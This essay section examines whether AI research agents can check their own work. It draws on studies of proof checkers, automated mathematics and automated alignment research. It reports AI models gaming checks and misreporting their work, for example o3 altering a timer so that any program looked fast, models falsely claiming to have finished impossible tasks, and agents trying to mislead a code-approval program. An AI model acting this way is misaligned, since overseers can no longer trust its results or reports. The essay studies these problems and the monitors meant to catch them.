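METR has found clear cases of AI models knowingly cheating. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the difference arose partly because the research tasks let the model see the whole scoring program. On one research task, o3 cheated every time. On another, which was to write a fast program, it altered the timer so that any program would look fast. When METR asked o3 whether its behaviour was what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times.

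Newer models still cheat when they can't succeed honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These rates would be lower in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible, but research includes many tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as showing that a useless training method works. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, also records explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

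Cheating can make a model's abilities very hard to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust. If the model's success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's did, the two horizons imply success rates of about 45% and 84% on a 16-hour task. That would mean the model cheated its way to a passing score in roughly four attempts out of ten. This is a rough illustration, because METR has little data on tasks this long.

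If a model knows it is cheating, developers may be able to use that knowledge, for example by having a separate copy that gains nothing from a high score review the work. The remaining problem is then motivation, as the questioner said of the vending machine. But a false result does the laboratory the same damage whether or not the AI believed it. Training may also blur the distinction between cheating and being fooled. If a grader keeps rewarding a certain kind of false success, a model could learn to produce it by habit, without representing it as false.

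### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has the best available protection against convincing mistakes. A mathematician or an AI can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, however persuasive the proof is. In the false proof that 2 = 1, the checker would reject the step that cancels a − b, because the rule for cancelling requires a proof that a − b isn't zero.

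If a proof checker has no bugs and the proof it accepts adds no assumptions, the theorem as written follows from the axioms. But the checker can't show that it is the theorem people had in mind, or that it is worth proving.

This gap has already caused confusion. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but the listed version of the problem omitted a restriction from the original paper. Without it, 1 could be among the powers added together, which made the problem much easier, and the intended version remained open. A person had made the mistake in the statement, and checking the proof would not have revealed it.

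In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found that such misreadings are common. They ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. The system checked its own solutions in ordinary mathematical language and put forward about 200 that experts could grade.

| Experts' verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
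| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Even after the system's own check, more than two solutions were wrong for each valid one. A formal checker would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs, but it would have accepted the 50 misreadings if someone had formalised the problems in the same mistaken way. The researchers found existing solutions in the literature for some of the remaining 13. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the share of wrong proofs is probably out of date, but formal checkers still can't detect that a problem was misread when it was formalised.

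Developers can also train models to check informal proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes a proof together with an assessment of it. A separate verifier scores the proof as 0, ½ or 1. The researchers noticed that a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws that weren't there, so they trained it with another model that checks whether the flaws are real. The main model's reward is roughly

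reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own assessment)

Under this rule, a worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model describes it as worthless, and nothing if the model describes it as perfect. Before this training, the model often declared its proofs correct when the verifier could easily find errors in them. The trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard math contest for university students, using a great deal of computing power for repeated attempts and checks.

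This result counts against the idea that language models are inherently unable to verify their own work. But contest problems have agreed standards for a complete proof, and much AI research has no comparable standard. The self-checking can also only be as good as the verifier that trains it.

### Two papers that failed review

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no automatic score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to judge the results. One question was how to control a language model's character traits, and the other was how to detect a change in the data reaching a certain type of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics chips.

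The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and self-verification succeeded in several cases. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and one caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main finding. On five occasions, copies working under an agent invented or misrepresented results, and the supervising agent, which had been told to double-check their work, found the problem each time.

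The agents did worse at judging what their evidence could support. They dropped promising ideas after negative results on small or artificial datasets. One agent discarded six approaches to detecting changed data within fourteen hours, and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents were too quick to believe that their ideas had failed, which is almost the reverse of the self-deception the sceptic described. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that trusts it will discard 70% of its good ideas. Checking the calculations doesn't prevent this, because they can be correct even when the experiment is too small.

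The agents also made poor use of good criticism. A copy of the model refereed the drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and both gave too much weight to one lenient outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts, and may have preferred their own approaches. The study also discloses that some of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The drafts had plain faults, so the verdicts don't look wrong, but these limitations are a reason not to generalise far from them.

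### Ten problems with a score

The best contrary evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published the same month. In that study, agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. These agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why they did so much better.

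Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these scores (the nth root of the product of n scores), so an agent couldn't do well by exploiting one benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average is 67.5% but the geometric mean is zero.

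The researchers excluded methods that reduced the model's general abilities too much. They also kept one benchmark secret for each problem and tested methods on larger models. The leading method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten problems. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise in this way.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead would be luck.

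In an early trial with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on a behavioural test, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence than the main experiments because Sonnet 5 was improving the Opus model's score on that same test.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, though it may have missed others. Most of the flagged agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so it wasn't fooling itself. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the program that approved their code. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem, and the researchers didn't report any of the flagged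 methods as a winner.

Very little of this depended on the agents' ability to reject their own bad results, because the secret benchmark, the isolated evaluator and the code monitor did the rejecting. Each agent also had to write down its method before seeing the score, which stopped it from inventing a justification afterwards. For research that people can measure this well, the AI itself probably doesn't need robust self-verification.

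### Research that is hard to check

Besides whether the work had a score, the two studies differ in that Chen's agents could try about 150 methods on a problem, while each of Kirgis's agents had to turn one project into a publishable paper. Still, their results fit a distinction several researchers had already drawn. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether the result is right, and fuzzy if they can't. Writing code for an experiment is fairly crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a much more capable model is fuzzy.

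Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work: work that only has to raise a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research that people can evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and hopes this research will produce better ways of checking the rest. If he is right, a laboratory could start with AI researchers that verify their own work poorly and use them to develop the verification methods it lacks.

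The difficulty is greater in safety research than in work on making models more capable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities work usually gets quick feedback, because a useless method produces a model that does no better on tests. Researchers can't responsibly test a new model's safety by releasing it to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, and a mistake may become visible only after it has done great harm. Automated research could therefore speed up AI progress for some time while its conclusions about safety remained unreliable.

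Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. That proportion largely determines how much research a laboratory can automate without AI that has good judgement.

### Does fresh feedback solve the problem?

People can update a grader. In the discussion of FAR AI's essay, one participant argued that a weak reward model just requires more corrections, because people can mark down each exploit as it appears. The participant added that companies already trained models successfully this way, and that more capable models seemed to need fewer corrections.

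The FAR AI researcher's doubt was about how many corrections the reward model would need. Suppose that whether a result is an exploit depends on 20 yes-or-no features. If the reward model can learn about each feature separately, about 20 well-chosen corrections may be enough. If it has to learn every combination separately, it needs 2^20 corrections, or about a million, which is too many to be practical.

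Results so far are mixed. Sakana's benchmark improved a good deal after one round of repairs, while the Go program KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of attack and defence. The time each correction takes also matters. Chen's agents could test a method in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those.

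The reply also assumes that the people giving feedback can recognise the errors, as the participant accepted. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assumption weakens as training goes on. Suppose that an AI's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If each round of training removes errors from later work in the same proportions, the numbers change as follows:

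| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of all errors that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The work has improved from 100 errors to 9, but the reviewers have gone from catching most errors to missing most of them, and they may trust the work more than ever. Enough fresh feedback can make up for a weak grader if someone can eventually see the mistake, for example by running a kernel on new inputs. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help with mistakes that nobody can see.

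### Can people and other AI systems do the checking?

For work without a reliable test, a laboratory could rely on human reviewers, but they are few and often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. People wrote those papers, and reviewers know how to look for human mistakes, but an AI may make less familiar ones. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model.

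Carlsmith notes that people judge research partly by the process behind it, including whether the researcher was honestly trying to get it right. This is harder for reviewers to know about an AI than about a human colleague.

More studies, like a second checker, help only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that probability is at least 5%. Research agents that are copies of one model are likely to share assumptions.

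A different AI system could review the research, so the agent doing it wouldn't need to verify its own work. But once people stopped reading the results, the laboratory would need at least one AI that could verify them reliably. Automating hard-to-check research without human review therefore probably requires the system as a whole to be adversarially robust, though not necessarily each agent in it.

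It is hard to say how close current models are to filling this role. The AI referee in Kirgis's study was right to reject every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so a referee that rejected any draft it was given would have done just as well. If the AI referee can also recognise good work, developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents, much as DeepSeek did with proofs. In that case, the agents in Kirgis's study lacked something besides verification, because they had the right verdict and still carried on with the same project.
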